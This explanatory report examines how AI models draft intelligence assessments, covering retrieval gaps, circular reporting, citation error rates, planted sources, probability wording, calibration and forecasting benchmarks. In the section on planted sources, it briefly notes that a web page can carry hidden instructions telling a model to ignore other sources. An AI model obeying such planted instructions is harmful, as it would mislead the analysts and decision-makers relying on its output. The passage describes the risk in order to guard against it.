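A citation added after the model has written a judgment shows that a matching passage exists, but not that the model relied on it. Notes that the model inserts while writing do not prove reliance either, because they can be inaccurate, as can a model's explanation of its own reasoning.

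Suppose the store holds three relevant reports. On 4 May a CIA source said that a cousin at the docks had seen two batteries arrive. On 6 May an allied service reported two batteries at the port. On 8 May an imagery analyst wrote that the vehicles at "Qessah" were inflatable decoys.

The model never sees the most important report, the imagery report, because it spells the port's name differently and does not mention air defence, so it ranks eleventh, below the cutoff. A reader could not detect the omission from the finished text, because every citation leads to a real report. Access controls can also keep important reports from the model, since a system that respects them must leave out reports that the analyst is not cleared to read. An inspector would need the query and the full ranking to find the omission later. ICD 206 requires an agency to keep a record of a chat session for at least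 a year if an analyst cites it as a source, but it does not require anyone to keep the list of passages that ranked below the cutoff.

The draft also states the arrival as a fact, leaving out the caveat that the CIA's source saw nothing himself and was passing on what a cousin had told him. A reader will discover the omission only by opening the note.

The two reports that the model did use may have the same source. If the allied service also got its information from the cousin, the second report adds no evidence. This is *circular reporting*, in which one claim arrives through several channels and looks like independent confirmation. Such repetition strengthened the case on Iraq's weapons. Retrieval can make the problem worse, because copies of a claim resemble each other and so tend to rank together. Ten versions of the cousin's story could fill all ten places and push out the report that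 contradicts it.

ICD 206's preference for the most original source is meant to help here. ICS 206-01 goes further for open sources. Pangea Research explains that when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created the data, where it is hosted, and any changes made to it. Classified reporting is harder to trace because agencies deliberately disguise their sources' identities. Software that compares the two reports on Port Kessa cannot discover the cousin they share, though someone with access to both services' source files might.

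Finished intelligence can also feed back into new AI-written judgments. Agencies must submit their products to a shared library, and a retrieval system that searches it could return last month's AI-written assessment alongside the raw reports. Unless the system follows that assessment's endnotes, it will count the assessment as another source.

Finally, none of the three reports mentions an arms shipment. The model may have picked up the idea in training, perhaps from old news stories about the port. If that clause had no note, a reader could at least see that it was unsourced. But the note comes at the end of the sentence, so it appears to cover both halves. An analyst may infer a motive that no report states, but ICD 203 requires the text to make clear that the motive is a judgment.

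### How often citations fail

The public measurements of AI sourcing come from news assistants and from *research agents*, systems that search repeatedly and then write long reports with citations. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest study of news assistants in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31 percent of the answers, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45 percent. These are shares of answers, so an answer with one bad attribution and nine good ones could count as a failure. The models tested are also more than a year old.

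Research agents seem to do better, at least when each sentence is checked separately. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises DRBench, a 2025 test that set 100 PhD-level research tasks and checked whether each cited page supported the claim. The share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Anthropic's Claude with search.

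Even at 94 percent, an assessment with 40 citations would have two or three that fail, on average. If the errors were independent, which they probably are not, only about one such assessment in twelve would have no bad citations. At 78 percent, about nine of the 40 would fail.

DRACO, a more demanding test from 2026, used 100 tasks in ten fields, based on real requests to Perplexity. The best system scored 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy, which were the systems' weakest areas. The scores come from a marking scheme, so they do not mean that 35 percent of the citations were wrong, and comparing them with DRBench's results would not show whether agents had improved. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* points out that such tests do not usually check whether the cited web address exists.

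The way a test counts errors affects its results. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support, then reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support. Suppose two reports make ten claims each. The first has seven fully supported claims, two partly supported and one unsupported, while the second has eight fully supported and two unsupported. Both average 0.6, and the second has a higher share of full support despite having twice as many unsupported claims. Both measures also give key judgments and background details equal weight.

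*ReportBench* (2025) uses a model to extract statements from a report for checking, including factual claims that lack a citation. Its instructions for uncited statements exclude opinions, analysis and interpretation. That exclusion is reasonable for a test of facts, but it matters more in intelligence, where ICD 206 requires a citation wherever a *judgment* depends on a source. The check would skip an uncited judgment about why the batteries moved.

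Many research agents also divide the work, with one model planning, several others researching and writing notes, and another writing the report from those notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tries to find out which model introduced a mistake. According to its instructions for human annotators, each note numbers its sources separately, so source 3 in one note may be a different document from source 3 in another. A writer model that confuses the numbers will attach a real citation to the wrong claim. The annotators compare each sentence with the notes, plan and source list that the writer model received, so a sentence can count as faithful even if the researcher model misread the original document. An agency would have to check the notes against the original documents separately.

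These tests do not establish an error rate for classified files. Tracing claims to those files should be easier in some ways, because reports have fixed identifiers that let software confirm at once that a cited document exists, and broken or changed web links are less of a problem. But code names, inconsistent spellings and deliberate vagueness about sources make it harder. The public tests do show that a citation is only weak evidence that the source supports the claim, and agencies can copy their methods. An agency could take a few hundred sentences from its own AI drafts and have cleared analysts trace each one to the original report. It should do the same with papers written by people, because there seems to be no public figure for how often human analysts' citations fail.

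### Planted and machine-written sources

A citation can accurately support a sentence even when the source it cites was fabricated. This risk is growing for open sources, which ODNI aimed in its 2024–2026 strategy to make a "first resort" for collectors and analysts. The strategy also called for new training to deal with generative AI's "inaccuracies and hallucinations", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. That warning was mainly about analysts' own tools, but adversaries can use the technology too. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could generate convincing false material to mislead Western analysts. The company describes this as a risk rather than something it has observed China doing.

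To verify a video, investigators often *geolocate* it by matching its buildings, roads and hills to a known place. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* argues that a match now proves less, because AI can generate realistic scenes that fit the geography. A match suggests that the event could have happened there, but does not show that the footage is real.

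Volume is a problem even when nobody intends to deceive. If a hundred websites use AI to rewrite one mistaken article, a retrieval system may find a hundred differently worded passages that agree. A simple search for duplicates would miss many of them. A planted page can also contain hidden instructions to the model, for example to ignore other sources.

ICD 206's main defence against deceptive sources is the source descriptor, which may cover the possibility of deception. For an intelligence report, the descriptor normally originates with an officer who knows something about the source. For public information, analysts may write their own. If the AI writes the descriptor instead, it may produce a plausible paragraph about an unknown website without any basis for trusting the site.

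In November 2026, outsiders breached a system for analysing open-source intelligence. The CIA and ODNI had discovered the breach, according to *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), which cites a source who said that the exposure was limited and that the hack did not involve classified networks or information. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the disruption was over. *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (Xinhua, 2026), which summarises the original *New York Times* story, adds that open-source intelligence can include revealing data bought from vendors.

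These accounts describe exposure and disruption. They do not claim that the intruders altered or planted data, and they do not link the breach to an AI tool. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the value to an adversary is in seeing what analysts search for and which topics they track. Someone who knew that would also have a better idea of which false stories to plant and where, though nobody has reported that this happened.

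### Can machines check the citations?

Software can partly address these concerns because it checks citations far faster than people can. A reviewer with an hour may check five of 40 endnotes, whereas a model can compare all 40 with their sources in minutes. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* automates this comparison, tests its scores against those of human experts, and presents the method as a way to reduce manual work.

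Suppose an agency's drafts contain 1,000 citations, of which 60 are bad. A checker that catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones will raise 101 flags, 54 of them correct. Reviewers then examine 101 citations instead of 1,000, and if they judge every flag correctly, only six bad ones get through. Few agencies have the resources to get the same result by hand.

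The 90 percent figure is an assumption, and it could be much too high if the checker and the writer are the same model or were trained in similar ways. A model that mistook the cousin's story for an eyewitness account when drafting may well make the same mistake when checking. If the checker caught only half of the bad citations, 30 would get through. A model from another supplier might make different mistakes, but the agency would have to measure that too.

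Checking whether a passage supports a sentence also deals with only some of the problems:

| Problem | What software can do | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant report not retrieved | Search again with other spellings, and for contrary evidence | Reports outside the store or the user's clearance |
| Citation does not support the claim | Compare every sentence with its source | Misreadings that the checker shares with the writer |
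| Claim from training data | Flag factual claims without a source | A claim that shares a sentence, and a note, with a supported one |
| Lost caveat | Compare the hedges in the source and the draft | Doubts recorded in a different file |
| One origin counted twice | Group similar passages and follow stated provenance | Paraphrases and disguised human sources |
| Planted material | Look for copies and check a site's history | A careful fake on a trusted site |

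Repeated searching is probably the most valuable item here. A person who suspects something is missing might try three more searches, while a machine could try three hundred, including one for "Qessah". It would then have to show the analyst what it found, without silently discarding the decoys as irrelevant.

People are still needed when the evidence isn't in the documents, for instance to call the allied service and ask whether its source has a cousin at the docks. They should also trace the citations behind each key judgment themselves, along with a random sample of the citations that the checker passed. Without that sample, the agency would not know whether its checker was missing 6 or 30 bad citations in every thousand.

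## Do probability words mean the same when a machine writes them?

A report can cite the right sources and still mislead if its writer and reader attach different numbers to "likely". ICD 203 addresses this by assigning a fixed probability range to each term of *estimative language*, the words that express how probable something is. Language models use the same words fluently, but that does not show that the words stand for the same ranges in their output, or that the events they call "likely" happen as often as the range implies.

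### The seven bands

In 1951, an intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Kent described this in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed fixed odds for a handful of expressions.

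ICD 203's scale follows the same idea. ODNI gives analysts two parallel sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

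The directive strongly encourages analysts to stay within one set of terms, and a product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer. Britain's equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, also has seven bands but leaves gaps between them. It includes a term the American scale lacks, "realistic possibility", for roughly 40 to 50 percent.

### Why likelihood and confidence stay apart

The scale covers only likelihood, the probability that something will happen or is true. *Analytic confidence* is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. Under ICD 203, this confidence can depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

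An analyst might give a 50 percent chance both to a coin landing heads and to a president winning re-election in a country where the agency has no sources. The analyst would have high confidence in the coin estimate, because no further research would change it, but low confidence in the election estimate, because one good source might move it to 90 percent.

ICD 203 prohibits a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". Someone who reads "we have low confidence that an attack is very likely" could easily blend the two into "an attack is possible". A compliant judgment uses two sentences: "Country A will very likely keep its air defences at Port Kessa through June. Our confidence is low, because this judgment rests on one second-hand source." The reader now knows the estimate and that better collection might change it.

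Agencies have not always followed the rule. *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (Partridge, Mitchell and Cola, 2025) quotes the US review of the origins of COVID-19, in which four agencies and the National Intelligence Council assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. A model that learned from published assessments could do the same. This is one of the easiest breaches for software to catch, since it only has to look for a confidence phrase and a likelihood phrase in the same sentence.

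### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, roughly 70 of every 100 events given a 70 percent probability should happen. The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time gives a score of 0.25.

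Suppose a model calls ten events 70 percent likely and six of them happen. Each of the six adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the other four adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 2.5, so the average over the ten events is a score of 0.25, the same as answering 50 percent every time. If the model had said 60 percent, each of the six would have added 0.16 and each of the four 0.36, for a slightly better score of 0.24.

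The improvement is small because the model still did not separate the six from the four. Giving the six 90 percent and the four 10 percent would have scored 0.01. The Brier score rewards both calibration and *discrimination*, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. ICD 203's words hide some of that discrimination, because 60 percent and 70 percent are both "likely". A scorer who has only the finished text must assume a number, perhaps the middle of the band.

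One report cannot reveal poor calibration. An event called 70 percent likely should fail to happen three times in ten, and since the scale stops at 1 and 99 percent, no single outcome contradicts any of its terms. Ten forecasts are not much better, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 35 percent chance of seeing six or fewer of ten such events happen. The chance of 60 or fewer out of 100 is about 2 percent, and the chance of 600 or fewer out of 1,000 is negligible. These figures assume that the events are independent, however, and ten forecasts about the same war may provide little more evidence than one.

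David Mandel and Alan Barnes built such a record for human analysts in Canada. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), they scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts' main fault was hedging more than their results justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policy. The Iraq estimate had nearly the opposite fault, and the Canadian record is a more demanding standard for machines.

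### Do models use the words as people do?

The early experiments used models that are now badly out of date. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several others to put numbers on 17 probability expressions, and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 percentage points from the human median, more than half the width of ICD 203's band for the word. It matched people on "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 percentage points between English and Chinese prompts, which would have been a serious problem for anyone using it to summarise foreign reporting.

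Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested how well language models interpret other people's expressions of uncertainty. They gave 94 people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker described something using one of 14 expressions, such as "unlikely" or "probable", and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. For claims that nobody could check, such as whether the speaker's boss had two pets, seven of the ten models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did.

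They then switched to simple trivia claims, some true and some false. The speaker hedged both kinds in the same words, so the answers should have been the same. But the six best models gave answers that averaged 7 points lower when the claim was false, and for "possible" the gap was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller effect. A summarising tool with this flaw would make a source's hedged claim sound more certain when it agreed with the model's training and less certain when it did not. In 2002, such a tool might well have made each tentative report of Iraqi weapons sound firmer.

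More recent models handle the words themselves much better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, assigned to 11 expressions with norms from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally assigned them somewhat higher probabilities. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than the reader assumes, the reader will underestimate the risk. "Possible" was the least stable term, averaging about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people, so leaving it out of ICD 203 was probably wise. The experiment did not attribute the expressions to speakers, so it does not settle whether the problem that Belem and colleagues found persists.

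Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word represented. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, missed by 15 points. GPT-5.4 nano missed by 27, which is worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50. An agency that drafted with a large model and summarised with a small one to save money could lose the meaning of its hedges in the summary.

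Language models seem to be worse at describing how certain a prediction is than how likely the event is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated a prediction system that output 100 probability estimates, clustered tightly or loosely around some value. Nine models chose one phrase for the event's likelihood and another for the prediction's certainty. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures whether stronger phrases go with larger numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. It used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" however tightly the estimates clustered. Stating the exact figures in the prompt did not help. A different measure of spread raised the certainty score to 0.57, so the size of the gap depends partly on the scoring, but it remained large.

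The two 2026 studies differ on the direction of bias. The models Cerda-Mardini and colleagues studied tended to use words that overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. Petridis and colleagues' results suggest that readers would read too low a probability into the models' hedges. An agency would have to measure its own model's bias on its own kind of text.

Much of the vocabulary problem looks fixable. These experiments tested how models use the words by default, but an agency can put ICD 203's table in the model's instructions. Better still, it can have the model produce a number and let ordinary software pick the word. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) similarly uses a fixed table to match hedges to a model's measured confidence.

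Readers do not interpret probability words consistently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. They may therefore read "unlikely" as a higher probability for a missile launch than for an equally rare trade dispute. Printing the percentage next to the word would help.

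### What "high confidence" could mean for a model

In machine learning, "confidence" usually refers to a probability. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on language models, describes it as a score for how likely a prediction is to be correct. Its example is an image classifier that was trained only on cats and dogs and confidently labels a bird as one of the two. The score compares the options the classifier has, so it can be high even when none of them fits. An analyst applying ICD 203 would report low confidence, because nothing in the classifier's training bears on birds.

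A language model can also state its confidence when asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the answer is just more generated text, because training shows a model what confident writing looks like but not whether confident writers turn out to be right. That goes too far if it means that such statements carry no information, since many successful forecasting bots give their probabilities as ordinary text. But the warning fits "high confidence" well, because a model can reproduce this stock phrase of intelligence writing without counting any sources.

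Another option is to ask a model the same question many times and treat agreement among its answers as confidence. The Port Kessa example shows why this can fail. Both reports the model retrieved may come from one man's cousin, yet the model would probably conclude in all ten runs that the batteries had arrived. The agreement would show only that the model treats its evidence consistently.

An agency could instead make the model justify each confidence level with facts that a reviewer can check, such as the number of independent sources, their access, the age of the information, and the assumption that would most weaken the judgment if wrong. Under ICD 203, products should already note the causes of uncertainty and explain how they affect the analysis. "Low confidence: two reports, possibly one source, no imagery found" is much more useful than "low confidence" alone, and would give the reviewer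 a reason to look for imagery and perhaps find the report about the decoys.

### Asking the same question again

Running a model repeatedly on the same question shows how much of its answer is due to chance, but it cannot establish analytic confidence. Agencies can't really perform this check on people, because an analyst remembers the previous answer.

Current models give fairly stable numbers when asked the same question repeatedly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five runs of a forecasting system on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the forecasts was below 10 percentage points for 94 to 96 percent of the questions. For *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers requested three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96 percent of the variation was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the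 same response. In *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025), which uses models to score relations between pairs of countries, scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.91 to 0.96.

Numbers this stable can still produce different words. A standard deviation of 10 points is as wide as the "roughly even chance" band. If a model's forecasts averaged 50 percent with that much spread, about six in ten would fall outside the band and be reported as "likely" or "unlikely" instead.

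Yes-or-no conclusions can also change from one run to the next. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents repeatedly analysed identical data and decided whether it showed that financial returns were predictable. Two runs disagreed 12 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the model.

The main conclusion of an assessment from a single run may therefore be due to chance. Agencies could cheaply run the model 20 times, report the median and the spread, and keep all 20 answers for inspectors. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that repeat tests are still necessary when a model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. It lists tiny numerical differences in the computation and unannounced updates to the model among the causes of variation.

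### Forecasting against expert humans

Forecasting tournaments test how accurate AI systems' probabilities are, and the results improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

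Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, disputes it. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute concedes that its statistical extrapolation from that round becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), points out that a system could do very well on some ForecastBench questions by copying the market price, with little judgment of its own. These questions come from prediction markets, and ForecastBench supplies the price with them. By 11 August 2026, none of its 527 forecasters had beaten that price by a statistically significant margin. The superforecasters had not beaten it either, so this is no evidence that people are better.

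The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids an old human baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of leading bots scored against a team of professionals in each season. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

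| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in the summer only four did. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) now considers models close to the best people. He had argued a year earlier that they could not compete, but he also works with an AI forecasting company.

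The best AI systems thus predict public events over the next few months about as well as very good human forecasters. The same is not true of every model an agency might install. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the top ten, the score fell to −12.08. Metaculus reports that the bot that won in the spring ran several research tools in parallel and combined the results of multiple runs, a much more elaborate process than having a chatbot draft an assessment in one pass.

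The questions are also easier than most of those an intelligence agency faces. Typical ones were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study answered different questions using secret evidence, so comparing their scores directly with the bots' would mean little.

### Does scoring make machines easier to audit?

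Machine judgments should arguably be easier to audit than human ones. An analyst may make a few dozen forecasts a year, express them in words, and move to another post before the outcomes are known. An agency can require every forecast from a model to include a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. At 50 forecasts a day, the agency would have 1,000 in 20 working days and could score each one automatically when its deadline passed. If events called 70 percent likely happened only 60 percent of the time, software could correct later forecasts.

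Governments already score human forecasters this way. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) traces the practice to a tournament the US government funded in 2010, and names Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a later programme. To do the same for models, an agency would mostly need to keep the records.

However, an average score can hide poor performance on hard questions. Suppose a model scores 0.25 on 100 hard questions, no better than answering 50 percent every time, and then answers 900 easy ones at 99 percent, with 99 percent of those events happening. Its overall score would be about 0.03, which looks excellent. An inspector would need the list of questions and separate scores for the hard ones. An agency that judged its models by their average would be tempted to avoid the hard calls that ICD 203 requires.

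Warnings can also change what happens. If a model gives an attack an 80 percent chance and the government reinforces the border in response, the attack may never come, and the scorer will count a good forecast as a bad one. Human warnings have the same problem, but automatic scoring might hide it by recording that no attack came without recording why.

Probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are even harder to check. Suppose that events a model calls 2 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time, a serious error if they are coups or missile launches. In a hundred such forecasts, there is still about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer events, which would make the model appear well calibrated. For the first use of a new weapon, there may be no comparable cases at all. A good record on elections and arms deliveries is then only weak evidence that the model's forecast is reliable,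 particularly since, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes, models' assessments of their own reliability get worse on unfamiliar material.

Analysts never learn whether some of their most important judgments were right. Country A may never reveal why it moved its batteries, and the agencies that reviewed the origins of COVID-19 could not agree on an answer. An agency can partly get around this by scoring *indicators* instead, which are observable events that would be more likely under one explanation than another. If the batteries are protecting an arms shipment, cargo ships should arrive by the end of June. Under ICD 203, analysts should already include indicators where appropriate, and a model can generate and track far more than an analyst can. But a model could predict every ship correctly and still be wrong about the motive. To check the motive,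 reviewers have to read the evidence themselves, as the Senate's staff did with the Iraq estimate.

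## Can AI supply the alternative views that analysts must consider?

Analysts may never find out whether they were right about why Country A moved its batteries, but they can use *alternative analysis*, which means deliberately testing a judgment against rival explanations or outcomes. A language model can list ten rival explanations in the time an analyst takes to write down one. A fair evaluation would compare the model with analysts' existing techniques, which have done poorly in controlled tests.

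### What the rules require

Section 1017 of U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) gave the DNI 180 days to set up a process for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, which the act also calls "red-team analysis", and to put someone in charge of the process. Under Section 1019, official reviewers should look for alternatives, among other things, in finished intelligence. Both sections apply only where "appropriate", which leaves room to decide that a paper needs no alternatives.

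ICD 203's fourth tradecraft standard, on rival hypotheses, is more specific. ODNI considers alternatives particularly important when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have severe consequences. Analysts should discuss, among other things, each alternative's assumptions, likelihood and implications for US interests. They should also name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. Noting only that "other explanations are possible" does not meet this standard. ICD 203 separately requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias, but it does not name any techniques.

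The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that National Intelligence Estimates may also include agencies' alternate views, in the text or in footnotes. People actually hold these views, whereas a technique may produce objections that nobody believes.

### How the main techniques work

In *devil's advocacy*, one person argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. A *red team* is an outside group that attacks a conclusion, often by reasoning as the adversary would. The best-known structured method is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised to counter *confirmation bias*, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes.

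In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst lists the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst sets aside items that fit every explanation equally well, adds up the evidence against each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two items and lists indicators to watch for.

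Suppose an analyst has four items about Port Kessa and three explanations for the reported batteries. In this matrix, 0 means the item fits the explanation or has no bearing on it, −1 means the item counts against the explanation, and −2 means it counts strongly against it.

| Evidence | Real batteries guarding an arms shipment | Decoys meant to be seen | Real batteries on an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
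| A source's cousin saw two batteries arrive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An imagery analyst identified inflatable decoys | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Trucks that carry spare missiles entered the port | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Country A usually announces exercises and announced none | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The decoy explanation scores highest, by a narrow margin. The cousin's sighting, which started the inquiry, does not help the analyst choose between the explanations, because from the docks good decoys look like real batteries. The result depends almost entirely on the imagery report. Without it, the arms shipment would total 0 and the other two explanations −1 each. An analyst whose retrieval system missed that report could follow every step correctly and still favour the shipment.

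The matrix also doesn't show whether an explanation has been left out. Country A might have parked decoys beside real batteries to draw enemy fire. That explanation fits all four items, so it would rank above the other three, but it would be in the matrix only if somebody had thought of it.

### How well do the techniques work for people?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training in the technique and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him. According to a standard calculation, the right choice was the tribe with a 46 percent probability. Of the trained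 analysts, 36 percent chose it, compared with 33 percent of the untrained analysts and the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The training did change how people worked. Sixty percent of the trained group checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with 4 percent of the untrained group. But only 12 percent of the trained group took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 52 percent of the untrained group, and nine of the 25 trained participants reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Only five followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. ACH might do better if people followed it, but an agency has to judge the technique as its analysts will actually use it.

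Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a larger experiment with messier evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide in six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used vague words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. ACH users were no more logically consistent than the control group. The paper also describes an earlier study in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, in effect counting the same evidence twice. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

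Both experiments gave participants the hypotheses to weigh, so they could not show whether ACH helps people think of one that is missing. The evidence on that question is weaker but more encouraging. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority using structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. However, analysts who choose to use such techniques may be more thorough anyway, and a broader paper is not necessarily more accurate.

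Devil's advocacy can even backfire. An online summary of the RAND review cites 2001 research by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, who found that an assigned advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred, and that authentic dissent worked better. A model that an analyst tells to argue the other side is also an assigned advocate, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

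This is an easy standard for AI to meet in weighing evidence. Ordinary software can solve the tribes puzzle exactly because the puzzle includes all the probabilities. In real cases, analysts seldom have them all, and a person or a machine must first propose the explanations.

### How well do models generate hypotheses?

Early models did badly. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and four other models fictional case files from intelligence training, each containing 41 to 111 reports. The models had to ignore irrelevant reports and work out the hidden plot, but they mostly summarised what they read. A memory system that linked related reports helped them pick out the relevant ones, but didn't help much with finding the plot. One reason for the poor results was that a whole file did not always fit into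 a model's input, which is a much smaller problem now.

GPT-4 did better on a smaller case in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026), which used ten documents about fictional terrorist plots and an answer key of 15 hypotheses. When asked for hypotheses directly, GPT-4 covered ten, six of them in full detail. Untrained online workers in an earlier study had covered four, but they had captured 17 of the supporting facts in full, while GPT-4 mentioned six and gave none completely. When made to work step by step, GPT-4 covered nine facts but only three hypotheses. These results are only suggestive, because they come from one small case and an old model. Still, a list of bold explanations with thin support is a recognisable weakness and would not meet the standards in ICD 203.

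In July 2026, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues reported a much larger test of recent models in *Before the Action*. They collected 988 cases from six fields, including accident investigation and financial analysis. They removed the conclusions from experts' finished reports and asked 15 models to propose explanations worth investigating. An AI judge compared the answers in pairs, in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first one. The comparisons also included hypotheses extracted from the experts' own reports, with their source hidden.

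Three models ranked above the experts overall: hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each won about 71 percent of their comparisons, while the experts' hypotheses won 58 percent. In accident investigation, perhaps the field closest to intelligence analysis, only Sonnet 4.6 ranked higher than the experts. Results varied widely by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 21 percent of its comparisons. Zhong and colleagues also had models follow structured analytic techniques, which had mixed effects, much as they do for people.

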